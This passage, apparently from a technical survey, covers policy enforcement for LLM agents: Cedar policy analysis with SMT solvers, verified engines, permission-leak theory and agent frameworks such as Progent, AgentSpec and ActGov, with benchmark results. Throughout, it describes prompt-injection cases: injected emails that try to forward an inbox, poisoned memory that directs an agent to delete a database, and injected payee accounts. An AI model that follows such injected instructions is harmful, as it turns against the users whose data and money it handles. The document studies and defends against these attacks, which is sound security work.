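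Confirmation also requires someone to be there to answer. For scheduled jobs, Jin and colleagues have the host decide beforehand which tools are available, and a run that can't finish fails with an explicit error so that the scheduler can retry it or alert an operator.

### When one party can block the work

The main objection to deny-overrides is that it gives every party a veto. A careless rule from the payment company could stop all refunds, and so could an attacker who added a restriction in the customer's name.

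Limiting the scope of each veto removes much of the problem. A customer's rule should apply only to calls made for that customer, and an operator's rule only to its own agent. The payment company can already refuse refunds on its own server, whatever the retailer's engine decides, so a veto over them gives it no new power. Better error handling also helps. In XACML 3.0, a permit rule that hits an error doesn't block a call that another rule permits, because its answer could not have changed the result.

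Blocking a call can sometimes do damage, however. An agent that responds to a break-in may need to lock a stolen account immediately, and a forgotten deny rule could prevent this. Switching the whole system to permit-overrides would be a poor remedy, since any permit rule could then override any deny rule. Instead, the party that wrote the deny rule should add an exception to it, such as one for account locks during a declared incident. This takes more work, because someone has to foresee the emergency and get the rule's owner to agree.

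### Labels supplied by the tool provider

A tool provider also influences decisions through the description it publishes with the tool. Agentao's read-only mode relies on a label indicating whether a tool changes anything. As with the COAZ mappings that tool servers publish, a dishonest provider could falsify this label to get a file-deleting tool past step 2. Jin and colleagues don't assume that server descriptions are trustworthy and acknowledge that incomplete or manipulated descriptions weaken the system.

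The retailer can accept a provider's label without review if the label only makes checks stricter. If a provider labels its tool as needing confirmation when it doesn't, the result is at worst an unnecessary question. A label that relaxes a check, such as "read-only", should count only after someone at the retailer has reviewed the tool and recorded the label in the retailer's own policy. The retailer has to repeat the review when the provider changes the tool.

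One of Agentao's own examples trusts a value that the model supplies. The host lets the agent send a reply to a customer if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9, and an injected instruction could cause the model to write 0.95.

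## Proving what a policy allows before it is used

Once several parties have added rules to a policy, it is hard to tell what it allows by reading it. The retailer can test sample requests, such as refunds of $120 and $600, but it can't test them all. A refund amount in Cedar is a 64-bit integer with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and each amount can be combined with different customers, orders and dates. An agent that follows an injected instruction may well send a request that no tester thought of. For some policy languages, a program can check all possible requests at once.

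### From a policy to a formula

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and sets can be true. To use one, an analysis tool writes the policy as a formula and leaves the request r unknown. The refund rule becomes:

P(r) = (r.action = `process_refund`)
∧ (owner(r.order) = r.customer)
∧ (r.amount ≤ 500)
∧ (r.now ≤ purchased(r.order) + 90 days)

When an agent makes a call, the engine fills in the values and gets true or false. The solver works in the other direction and looks for values that make the formula true. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the rule could ever approve a negative refund. The tool gives the solver this formula:

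P(r) ∧ (r.amount < 0)

The solver finds a solution, such as a refund of minus $50 on order 8841. Cedar's validator did not flag that refund. If the retailer adds the condition `context.amount > 0`, the formula has no solution, because no number is both above and below zero. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable", a result that holds for every amount, customer, order and date.

The order records are unknown too. The solver can assign any owner and purchase date to any order, so the result doesn't depend on what is in the database today. Cutler and colleagues built a symbolic compiler that translates Cedar policies this way. It also represents errors, so a policy that fails during evaluation has no effect on the formula's result, just as it has none on the engine's decision.

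For a whole policy set with permit rules P₁ to Pₘ and forbid rules F₁ to Fₙ, the formula is:

Allow(r) = (P₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Pₘ(r)) ∧ ¬(F₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Fₙ(r))

A solver can expose the faulty fraud rule from the section on policy languages, which passed validation but had no effect when an order lacked the `fraudHold` field. The retailer asks whether Allow(r) can be true for an order without that field, and the solver returns an example.

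### The main checks

Most checks use the solver to test a short combination of these formulas. In the table, F(r) is true if any forbid rule applies, and r ranges over the requests for one action.

| Finding | Formula | The finding holds if there is |
|---|---|---|
| Permit rule P never applies | P(r) | No solution |
| P always applies | ¬P(r) | No solution |
| Forbid rules cancel P | P(r) ∧ ¬F(r) | No solution |
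| Another permit rule Q makes P redundant | P(r) ∧ ¬Q(r) | No solution |
| The new policy permits something the old one did not | New(r) ∧ ¬Old(r) | A solution |

AWS gives examples of the first three. A rule that requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where its author meant "or", never applies. A rule for orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100 units always applies. In the third, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, so the permission has no effect.

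The fourth check helps with a problem from the previous section, where a second permit rule with a higher limit raised the refund cap. The tool would report the older $500 rule as redundant, which suggests that someone has overruled it.

To compare two versions of a policy, the tool runs the last check in both directions. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced an open-source toolkit for these checks, names the four possible results:

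| New(r) ∧ ¬Old(r) | Old(r) ∧ ¬New(r) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | No solution | Equivalent |
| Solution | No solution | More permissive |
| No solution | Solution | Less permissive |
| Solution | Solution | Incomparable |

The old version needn't be a policy that anyone has used. *AutoCedar* (2026) relies on the fact that many requirements can themselves be written as Cedar policies. The retailer could write down the most it would ever allow, such as refunds of up to $500 on the customer's own orders, and check that every future policy stays within it. (Shi and colleagues' Progent also uses a solver to check policy updates.)

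### An exception that looks stricter

AWS's discount example shows how easy it is to misread a policy change. An agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone then adds a condition to the exception, so it applies only if the order is also for more than 200 units.

Let q be the number of units, and let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. The two versions are:

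Old = (q ≥ 50) ∧ ¬L
New = (q ≥ 50) ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

An extra condition usually makes a rule stricter. Here it narrows the exception, which widens the permission. The two comparisons simplify to:

New ∧ ¬Old = L ∧ (50 ≤ q ≤ 200)
Old ∧ ¬New = false

An order for 73 limited-edition units satisfies the first line, so the old policy blocked its discount and the new one allows it. The second line has no solution, so the new policy still allows every discount that the old one did, and the result is "more permissive". A tester could easily miss the change, because orders for 20 ordinary units, 60 ordinary units and 250 limited-edition units each get the same decision under both versions.

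A rewrite can also take away access by accident. In AWS's photo-sharing example, users may view photos they own and any public photo. A developer splits this rule into two permit rules and a forbid rule for private photos. Because a forbid rule overrides any permit rule, owners lose access to their own private photos. The tool reports the new version as less permissive. Moving the privacy test into an `unless` clause on the rule for public photos makes the new version equivalent to the original.

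### Why Cedar policies can always be checked

An analysis is sound if a report of no violations means there are none, and complete if every violation it reports is real. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its translation has all three properties, which limited what they could put in the language.

Cedar has no loops, mutable state or external calls, so every policy can be translated into a finite formula. The compiler translates only policies that pass the validator, which gives each expression a definite type. That type determines whether the compiler represents a value as a number, a string, a set or a record, and solvers have procedures for all of these.

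Nested groups were harder to handle. Cedar doesn't allow team A to be inside team B while B is inside A. Without this rule, the solver could produce a counterexample with such a pair and report a violation that can never happen. The compiler therefore adds the rule, but only for the users, teams and resources that the policy's expressions can refer to. Cutler and colleagues proved that this finite list is enough. Adding the rule for all teams would make the problem undecidable, because the number of possible teams is unlimited, and the solver may then run out of time.

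Languages with fewer restrictions can still benefit from a solver. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) introduced a checker for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which Kubernetes uses for some admission rules. One example rewrites "production and port 80, or production and port 443" without the second "production", and the checker reports that the new rule allows port 443 outside production. But applications can add their own functions to CEL, and the checker returns "inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a function it can't interpret. It also searches nested data only to a depth that the user sets, so a clean result on deeply nested arguments may deserve less confidence than one from Cedar.

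### Policy analysis in practice

Policy analysis is older than Cedar. In 2005, Fisler and colleagues presented Margrave, which compared versions of XACML policies using decision diagrams, which test conditions one at a time until they reach a result. Margrave supported only a limited part of XACML. AWS later built Zelkova to analyze the policies that control access to its cloud services. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that AWS runs Zelkova a billion times a day. Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it can raise a false alarm but should not miss a real violation.

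Checking a small Cedar policy set takes a fraction of a second. Cutler and colleagues rewrote the policies of three sample applications and checked whether the new versions were equivalent to the originals. Median times for translation and solving together ranged from 45 to 120 ms for correct rewrites and from 55 to 134 ms for faulty ones, which had one more action to check.

The faulty rewrites show that equivalence can depend on the schema. The original policy covered a group of actions and everything in it, while the new policies named each action separately. They were equivalent until someone added an action to the group. An agent's tools change often, so a team that groups tools this way should repeat the comparison whenever it adds a tool.

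Torlak ran a newer tool on eight sample applications published by Cedar's developers. Three of the applications contained rules that were redundant or that another rule had made ineffective. The largest run took 7 seconds for 448 queries, but it covered only 15 policies. Because the tool compares policies in pairs, the work could grow much faster than the number of policies, so these figures are of little use for predicting the run time on a store with thousands.

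AgentCore runs such checks when someone adds or changes a policy. As AWS's *Policy create and update* describes, it first checks the policy against the tools of every gateway that uses the policy engine. It then analyzes the policy together with all existing ones and rejects it if the analysis finds rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective. (It applies similar checks to policies that a language model drafts.)

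By default, AgentCore rejects a policy if the analysis reports any finding, but AWS lets the author turn this off for individual policies. Some authors will need to, because the check can't distinguish a rule that is meant to apply always, such as one that lets everyone call a harmless clock tool, from a mistake. Once the author ignores findings for that rule, AgentCore accepts it even if the analysis would also have found a real problem.

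### Is the engine itself correct?

All these checks assume that the engine's decisions match the formula. A proof about the refund rule is of little use if a bug in the engine allows the refund anyway. Cedar's developers therefore keep two versions of the engine, the production code in Rust and a short model in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks.

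*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists seven properties proved about the model, including default deny, deny-overrides, and the guarantee that policy order never changes a decision. It also reports proofs that evaluation always finishes and that the policy index never leaves out a relevant policy. The model has 1,673 lines, about a tenth as many as the Rust code, which makes it much easier to read and prove things about.

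The developers compare the two versions by differential random testing:

1. A generator invents a schema, data that fits it, a policy and a request.
2. The model and the Rust code both process them.
3. If the answers differ, at least one version has a bug.

Each test runs for six hours a day, and most go through millions of inputs. The developers also use random inputs to check some properties of the Rust code directly, for example that a policy stays the same when the program prints it and reads it back.

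| How the bug came to light | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the proofs | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparison of Rust and Lean | 10 | Rust accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and Lean did not |
| Direct tests of the Rust code | 11 | The parser misread patterns for matching text |

The random tests missed at least nine bugs, including the validator bug that the proof work found. The most worrying was in the Rust implementation of `in`, the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group. The generator never produced an input that triggered this bug, but the developers fixed it before they released Cedar as open source. Random testing tends to miss rare cases, and at one stage more than a third of the generated conditions in a typical run were just `true` or `false`.

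*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) criticizes Cedar for testing that its code matches its model instead of proving it. The paper's own system generates its enforcement code from the specification, which gives a proof that the two agree, but its policy language can express less than Cedar's. Disselkoen and colleagues considered running the Lean version in production but decided against it because Lean compiles to C code that is hard to debug and few programmers know Lean. Their choice seems a sensible compromise for a gateway that has to run every day.

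The analysis tools also need to be proved correct. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues proved only on paper that the translation to formulas is correct. Torlak has since proved this in Lean and verified five analyses, including checks for equivalence and for whether a policy denies everything. The proofs took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the programs. Once the framework existed, writing and verifying all five analyses took one working day.

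AWS's claim that the proven translation makes its results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production" is slightly too strong. The production engine is checked against the Lean model only by tests, AWS's own analysis service runs a Rust copy of the verified analyses, and nobody has verified the solver. These gaps are small compared with the usual ways a policy goes wrong.

### Assumptions that the solver cannot check

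A solver checks a policy against a property that someone has written down, so it is unlikely to find a problem with negative refunds if nobody asks about them. It can also report that a changed policy is "more permissive", but not whether the change was a mistake. The shop may want to discount limited-edition products because it has too many in stock, and only someone who knows the business can say so.

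Torlak's proofs also assume that the data fits the schema and that every user, group and resource mentioned in a policy or request has a record. Without this assumption, she writes, almost any interesting property can fail. The enforcement point must therefore ensure its data is complete before it asks for a decision.

The solver can correctly prove that AWS's sample 90-day rule blocks every refund with an order date more than 90 days old. But the agent supplies that date, which can be false even when the data is complete. The proof also doesn't cover calls that bypass the engine.

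### Agents that can grant permissions

The checks so far treat the policy as fixed and consider one request at a time. But some agents can change permissions, for example by creating helper agents and giving them tools. The retailer may then want to know whether any sequence of these changes could give the refund tool to an agent that should never have it.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a right can leak. They described permissions as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and a set of rights in each cell. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table by adding or removing rights, or by creating or deleting subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not have it before.

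Their proof uses the table's rows and columns to store the memory of a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, and uses the commands to imitate the machine's steps. The commands add a particular right only if the machine stops. Predicting whether that right will leak would then mean predicting whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible in general. An algorithm can predict leaks in restricted systems, such as those whose commands can't create new subjects or objects, although it may be very slow.

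This means that if a company lets agents create each other and give each other permissions under arbitrary rules, it can't count on a tool to find out where those permissions may end up. Some systems of agents can still be analyzed, so it is better to start with rules that are easy to reason about.

Suppose the retailer keeps a group G of agents that may hold the refund permission, and only staff can change its membership. At the start, no agent outside G has the permission. The retailer treats `grant_tool` as a tool call like any other and asks the solver about this formula:

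Allow(r) ∧ (r.action = `grant_tool`) ∧ (r.tool = `process_refund`) ∧ (r.recipient ∉ G)

If it has no solution, no single grant can give the permission to an agent outside G. Therefore no sequence of grants can either, however many helpers the agents create, and the solver doesn't have to examine sequences.

This works only if agents have no way to change permissions except `grant_tool`. A tool that edits the policy or the membership of G would defeat it, and so would a less obvious tool, such as `update_order`, if it lets an agent change an order's purchase date or owner. The refund rule depends on both fields, so an agent that can edit them can make any order refundable. The retailer should therefore control `update_order` as strictly as refunds.

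## Rule frameworks built for language-model agents

The retailer's refund rule is the same in every conversation, so it can be written once and checked before any agent runs. A general assistant needs different permissions for different tasks. It needs to send email when the user wants to write to Alice, but a permanent rule that allows this also permits `send_email` while the agent summarizes an inbox. In the to-do list case from the first section, such a rule would have allowed the theft.

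Since 2025, researchers have designed several rule frameworks specifically for agents. Their rules test a tool's name and arguments, much as Cedar's do, but also specify what happens after a refusal. Some frameworks use rules written for a single task and change them as the task proceeds.

### Progent's rules

In Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, a policy is a list of rules of this form:

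```
effect tool when { conditions }, fallback action

effect:      allow | forbid
conditions:  tests on the tool's arguments, using
             <, ≤, =, in, match, and, or, not
action:      end the run | ask the user | return a message
```

The `match` operator compares text with a pattern, so a rule can allow any email address in the company's domain. Conditions can also test a list's length or one of its elements.

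Suppose customer 204 has two recent orders, 8841 and 8902. A policy for this conversation might be:

```
forbid process_refund when { amount <= 0 or amount > 500 },
    fallback ask the user
allow process_refund when { order in [8841, 8902] },
    fallback return "This order is not eligible."
```

These rules can't read the order's record or the customer's identity, so the requirement that the customer own the order has to be written as a list of order numbers. This is practical only because the policy lasts for one conversation. The list should come from the order database, because otherwise an injected note could add an order to it.

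The engine handles each call in four steps:

1. It selects the rules for the tool in question.
2. It puts the forbid rules before the allow rules.
3. It goes through them until it finds one whose conditions hold. An allow rule lets the call run, and a forbid rule replaces the call with that rule's fallback.
4. If no rule applies, it refuses the call and uses a default fallback.

This is deny-overrides with default deny. A $120 refund on order 8841 runs, and a $600 refund triggers the forbid rule. A $120 refund on order 9015 matches neither rule, so the agent gets the default message instead of "This order is not eligible." In the published procedure, only a forbid rule can trigger its own fallback, so an author who wants special handling for a refusal has to write a forbid rule for it.

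The retailer can't rely on the fallback "ask the user" to authorize a $600 refund, because the user is the customer and would approve it. That question has to go to a supervisor.

When Progent blocks a tool call, it returns by default a message that explains why the call failed and encourages the agent to finish the user's task with other tools or arguments. An earlier version of the Progent paper describes a test of this on an agent that answers questions about medical records by writing code. An attacker had poisoned the agent's memory so that it would delete the database. After Progent blocked the deletion, the agent rewrote its code and completed the user's task.

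### Permanent rules and task rules

An organization also needs rules that hold in every task. Progent calls these generic policies and checks them first. The task's own policy decides only if the generic policy neither allows nor forbids the call. Let A_G and F_G be the calls that the generic policy allows and forbids, and A_T the calls that the task policy allows. The combination then allows

A_G ∪ (A_T \ F_G).

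Shi and colleagues state that this set always lies within A_G, but their procedure does not ensure that. For example, a generic policy that only forbids email allows no calls itself, yet a task policy could still allow `get_order`. The procedure does prevent a task policy from allowing a call that the generic policy forbids.

The retailer should therefore write its $500 cap as a generic forbid rule. A generic rule allowing refunds up to $500 would be final, so the agent could refund order 9015 whatever the task policy contained.

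### Narrowing and expanding a policy

Progent uses a language model to write policies, because writing one by hand for every request is impractical. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the tool's result, which could contain an injection. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

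For the to-do list in Alice's email, the policies develop like this:

| Policy | Calls it allows | Type of update |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Search for Alice's email with that subject line | First policy |
| P₂ | Also read recent emails, look up Slack details and post to Slack | Expansion |
| P₃ | As P₂, but post only to the user's own Slack handle | Narrowing |
| P₄ | As P₃ | No change |

The injected instruction to forward the inbox arrives just before P₄. If the model identifies it as an injection, the policy stays the same. If the model follows it and proposes a rule that allows `send_email`, an SMT solver detects the new permission.

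The solver compares the old and new policies one tool at a time, using the same kind of formula as Cedar's analysis. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Progent applies narrowings automatically, while any other update is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose the current policy allows refunds of up to $500 on orders 8841 and 8902. Once the customer has named an order and an amount, the model might propose allowing refunds only on order 8841, up to $120. The old policy already allowed every refund that the new one allows, so this is a narrowing. If the model instead proposes a limit of $600 on order 8841, the solver finds a refund of $501 that the old policy would have refused, so the update is an expansion even though it also removes order 8902.

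Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker fully controls the model that proposes the updates, because the solver checks only the proposed update, not the reasons for it. However, an attacker can still narrow the permissions. If an injected note led the model to drop the Slack permission, the user's task would fail.

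### Why the approver matters

Progent's operator chooses who or what approves expansions:

- **Approve everything.** The policy can then grow at any step, so monotonic confinement offers no protection.
- **Deny everything.** The policy can never allow more than the first one did. In the to-do case, the agent could find Alice's email but do nothing with it.
- **Decide by tool.** The operator might approve tools that read trusted local data and send all other requests to a person.
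- **Ask a person.** The protection then depends on whether that person can recognize a malicious request.

The last option is harder than it sounds because Alice's to-do list and the injected instruction both reach the agent in emails, and both lead to requests for new tools. The only difference is that the user told the agent to follow Alice's list. A prompt such as "Allow `send_email`?" doesn't show this, so the person also needs to see which email led to the request.

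The number of approval requests may be manageable. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for injected instructions, only 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues had permanently allowed the common read-only tools, which probably lowered that figure.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that Progent's updates depend on a model filtering malicious instructions out of tool results. They recommend that a separate model evaluate the updates in isolation. Their description of Progent omits the solver check, which answers much of the objection if someone reviews the expansions, but not if Progent approves them automatically.

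The earlier version of the Progent paper shows that unreviewed policy updates can make attacks more successful. When Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, wrote the policies, attacks on banking tasks succeeded 2.1% of the time if the first policy stayed fixed and 31.9% of the time if the model could update it. On Slack tasks, the rate rose from 0% to 35.2%. With GPT-4o, updates reduced the success rate on banking tasks from 9.7% to 2.8%, but it rose to 12.5% when the attacker added a sentence telling the model to permit the necessary tools.

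### Progent's own results

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. They approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a user who ignores security. The results therefore measure how well the model writes policies and don't test monotonic confinement.

On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy, written before the agent read any outside content, provided most of the protection, lowering the rate to 2.5% on its own. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In the earlier version, most of the remaining ASB attacks used malicious tools with names and descriptions very close to those of legitimate ones.

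Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report in *NOMOS* that task success on AgentDojo without an attack fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. The earlier Progent paper gives the same two values and slightly higher attack success rates (41.2% without Progent and 2.2% with it). It also reports that task success during attacks rose from 53.4% to 61.2%, because an agent that can't carry out the attacker's task is more likely to finish the user's. On ASB without an attack, task success fell from 72.5% to 71.0%.

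The same tests show the value of rules about tool arguments. With a defense that only removed tools the task did not seem to need, attacks still succeeded 8.4% of the time, and task success fell to 66.0%. Such a filter has to keep or remove the entire payment tool, whereas a Progent rule can allow payments to one account and refuse them to another.

Writing the rules takes far longer than checking them. In the earlier version's measurements, an average AgentDojo task took 13.25 seconds:

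| Part of the task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The agent's own work | 4.50 |
| Writing the first policy | 1.55 |
| Updating the policy | 7.20 |
| Checking calls against the policy | 0.002 |

A task took almost three times as long with Progent as without it. Writing the policy in advance avoids nearly all of this delay.

### Banking tasks that do not name the payee

Yu and colleagues ran Progent's public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They used Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter open model, both as the agent and to write the policies. They have a competing system, but they made only small changes to Progent and used the same tasks, injections and scoring for every defense.

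| | No defense | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 46.5% | 5.6% |
| Task success without an attack | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| Task success during attacks | 64.9% | 52.1% |

Progent still stopped most attacks, but the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks fell much more than in Shi and colleagues' tests. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 banking tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 31 percentage points. A smaller model may also write worse policies than GPT-4o. The rerun covers only model-generated policies because the public code includes no hand-written ones.

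The 16 successful attacks all came from a few user requests, none of which named the recipient's account. Nine involved a request to pay a bill "like last month", and three involved a bill stored in a file. The other four involved refunds in which the recipient had to come from the transaction history.

That omission matters because of how Progent writes its first policy. The instructions published with the earlier version tell the model to restrict an argument only if the user's request contains explicit information about it. "Pay the bill like last month" gives no account number, so the policy allows a payment to any account. If an injection then supplies the attacker's account, the policy already allows the payment, so the solver reports nothing and the approver never gets a chance to reject it.

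Once the agent has looked up last month's payment, the model can restrict the recipient to that account in a later update, as GPT-4o's updates apparently often did. This works less well for the bill in the file, because the account number comes from a document that the attacker may have altered. A permanent rule that limits payments to known payees would block the attacker. Yu and colleagues' own system enforced such a rule in these tests, but it also refused the genuine payment in the bill-file task because that payee was new too.

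### AgentSpec's triggers and interventions

The system in Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), *AgentSpec*, starts from an event in the agent's run. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and an action to enforce. One of its examples concerns a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user means his son, but the agent might find a colleague with the same name. The rule asks for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member:

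```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

1. The agent proposes a transfer, and the trigger activates the rule before the transfer runs.
2. AgentSpec evaluates the condition. The exclamation mark means "not".
3. If the recipient is Bob the son, the condition is false and the transfer proceeds.
4. If it is Bob the colleague, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user.

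A trigger can also be the end of the agent's task or a change in its surroundings, such as the start of rain for a self-driving car. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the action, run a different one, or have the language model review its own plan. Self-review is weak against prompt injection because the injected text may also influence the review.

A rule's conditions must all hold, so expressing "or" requires a second rule. The rule is easy to read because the difficult check is in `is_to_family_member`, a function that a developer has to supply. If that function compares only first names, it will match the colleague as well as the son.

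Unlike Progent, AgentSpec allows actions by default, so an agent could use a newly added payment tool unchecked until someone wrote a rule for it.

Wang and colleagues report these results:

| Agent | Result with AgentSpec | Result with rules written by OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | Stopped over 90% of unsafe executions | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Acts in a simulated home | Stopped all hazardous actions in ten categories | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
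| Drives a car | Complied with the law in all scenarios | Prevented violations in five of eight scenarios |

Checking the rules added only milliseconds. In the home test, the rules written by o1 (a 2024 model) rarely intervened without cause (95.56% precision), but they missed almost three in ten hazards (70.96% recall). AgentSpec lets those actions go ahead by default. Wang and colleagues sensibly intend for a person to review such rules before use.

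These results can't be compared with Progent's results on AgentDojo, because these tests measure whether an agent does something dangerous, such as running a destructive command or starting a fire, while AgentDojo measures whether an outsider can hijack the agent. The results also don't show how many legitimate tasks the rules interrupted.

### ActGov: the model labels, the rules decide

A rule about the recipient of a payment is more useful if it can depend on where the account number came from. This is hard to establish with ordinary code, because the agent may have read the number in an email, reformatted it and combined it with other text. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to establish where the number came from, but not to decide whether the call may run.

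ActGov describes each call by a fixed set of facts, which it calls records. They come from three sources:

- Ordinary code computes facts such as whether a call sends data out, or whether the user still has to approve something.
- A language model labels facts that require reading text. It must choose from a short list of values, for example for the origin of an argument.
- Logical rules combine these facts into new ones, such as whether the payment goes to the intended recipient.

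Fixed rules then determine from the facts whether the agent may take an action. The rules limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's task needs, and they prohibit some actions in every task. Under certain conditions, they also require the agent to do something before it acts, such as get approval.

In the earlier example of the bill in the file, the agent proposes a payment and the model labels the account number as coming from outside content. A rule can then require the user's approval for any payment to such an account. This works even if the user's request doesn't mention the number, so it avoids the gap in Progent's first policy. But if text in the bill misleads the model into labeling the number as coming from the user, the rule allows the payment.

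In ActGov, a language model proposes rules before deployment, based on tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and failed defenses. An SMT solver checks for violations of security requirements that the developers have specified, and administrators review the rules. The rules then stay fixed, so ActGov doesn't need a solver or new policies while the agent works. A clean solver result covers only the specified requirements and can't show that a label is true, though Zhang and colleagues claim that it guarantees the absence of exploitable loopholes.

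Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov and Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on instructions from third parties. The table gives results for two of their four agent models. "Tasks" means task success without an attack, and "attacks" means attack success rate.

| Defense | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
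|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | | | | |
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| **Qwen3.6-Flash** | | | | |
| None | 85.7% | 6.9% | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 65.3% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 1.1% |
| ActGov | 71.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 0.4% |

Progent's design may explain its poor task success on AgentDyn. If the agent learns what to do from outside content, the initial policy can't contain the necessary permissions, so the task depends on expanding the policy later. Zhang and colleagues describe their version of Progent as using predefined privileges, which leaves it unclear whether they approved any expansions. A setup that denied expansions would probably fail many of these tasks.

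The comparison also favors ActGov because its developers used half of each benchmark's attack cases to improve its rules over ten rounds with human review, while Progent had no such preparation. ActGov does much worse in unfamiliar settings. With rules developed on AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks, and with rules developed on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks. No attacks succeeded in either case, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes so few tasks. A company would need to prepare new rules for its own tools, and human review seems to help. With a fully automatic process and less training data, task success on AgentDyn ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%, depending on the model that wrote the rules.

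Without any defense, only 3.6% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded even against GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. The attacks were therefore probably weaker than those in Progent's own tests, so a success rate of zero is weaker evidence that a defense works than it would be against a stronger attacker.

### GuardAgent and ShieldAgent

Some frameworks use a language model to help decide whether an agent may act. According to Yu and colleagues, GuardAgent uses a second model to write and run code that checks each request, while ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents into a structure that handles them probabilistically. A model then reasons over ShieldAgent's rules when the agent tries to act.

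Unlike fixed rules, a model can judge the meaning of free text. But it is inconsistent, like any LLM judge, and an attacker can try to mislead it if it reads the same content as the agent. GuardAgent still has both problems even though it uses code, because a model writes new code each time. Wang and colleagues add that developers have to set up GuardAgent by hand for each agent.

Checking a call with a model also takes much longer than checking it against a rule. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented PolicyGuard, another system in which a model checks every call that changes data, customer-service conversations took 74% longer on average.

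| Framework | Who writes the rules | Model at decision time | Overhead | Likely failure under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model for each task; people for permanent rules | No, but a model may update the policy between calls | About 2 ms per task for checks, 8.75 s for policies | The policy leaves an argument open, or the approver accepts a malicious expansion |
| AgentSpec | Developers, or a model with human review | Only if a rule calls for self-examination | Milliseconds | No rule covers the action |
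| ActGov | A model, with checks by a solver and people | Yes, to label facts | A model's reading time when a fact needs a label | The model gives a false label |
| GuardAgent | A model, as code for each request | Yes | At least one model response per request | The attacker misleads the guard model |
| ShieldAgent | Extracted from policy documents | Yes, to reason over the rules | Model reasoning for each decision | The attacker misleads the guard model |

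The retailer doesn't need a model to decide on refunds, since the amount, owner and date are in fixed fields. It can write limits on these fields by hand as permanent prohibitions and let a model narrow the remaining permissions for each conversation. A mistake by the model may block a legitimate refund or leave too many orders open, but it can't raise the $500 cap.

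## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

An engine can apply the refund rule using only the current call and the order it refers to. Suppose the retailer also runs an assistant for its own staff, with tools to look up customers, search the web and send email. The retailer wants another rule that forbids the assistant from emailing an address outside the company once it has read a customer's record.

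An engine that checks each call on its own cannot enforce a rule against emailing outsiders after looking up customer data. Suppose an assistant's job includes both looking up customers and emailing suppliers. Emailing a supplier before looking up a customer is harmless, but an email sent afterward could contain the customer's data. A stateless policy has to either ban outside email entirely or allow it at any time. To enforce the rule, the engine has to store some information about earlier calls.

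### Security automata

In 2000 Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave such rules a precise form, the security automaton. It consists of:

- a set of states, including one or more starting states;
- a set of steps that the program could take;
- a function δ, where δ(q, a) is the set of states that can follow state q after step a.

A monitor tracks the set S of states that the program could currently be in. Before the program takes step a, the monitor collects δ(q, a) for every q in S. If the result is empty, the monitor halts the program. Otherwise, the monitor allows the step and the result becomes the new S.

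Two states are enough for the email rule:

| State | Proposed call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | `get_customer` | Exposed |
| Clean | Anything else, including outside email | Clean |
| Exposed | `send_email` to an outside address | None, so the monitor halts the run |
| Exposed | Anything else | Exposed |

Nothing leads from Exposed back to Clean, so the restriction lasts until the session ends. The engine has to store only one bit per session. (A stateless policy is an automaton with a single state.)

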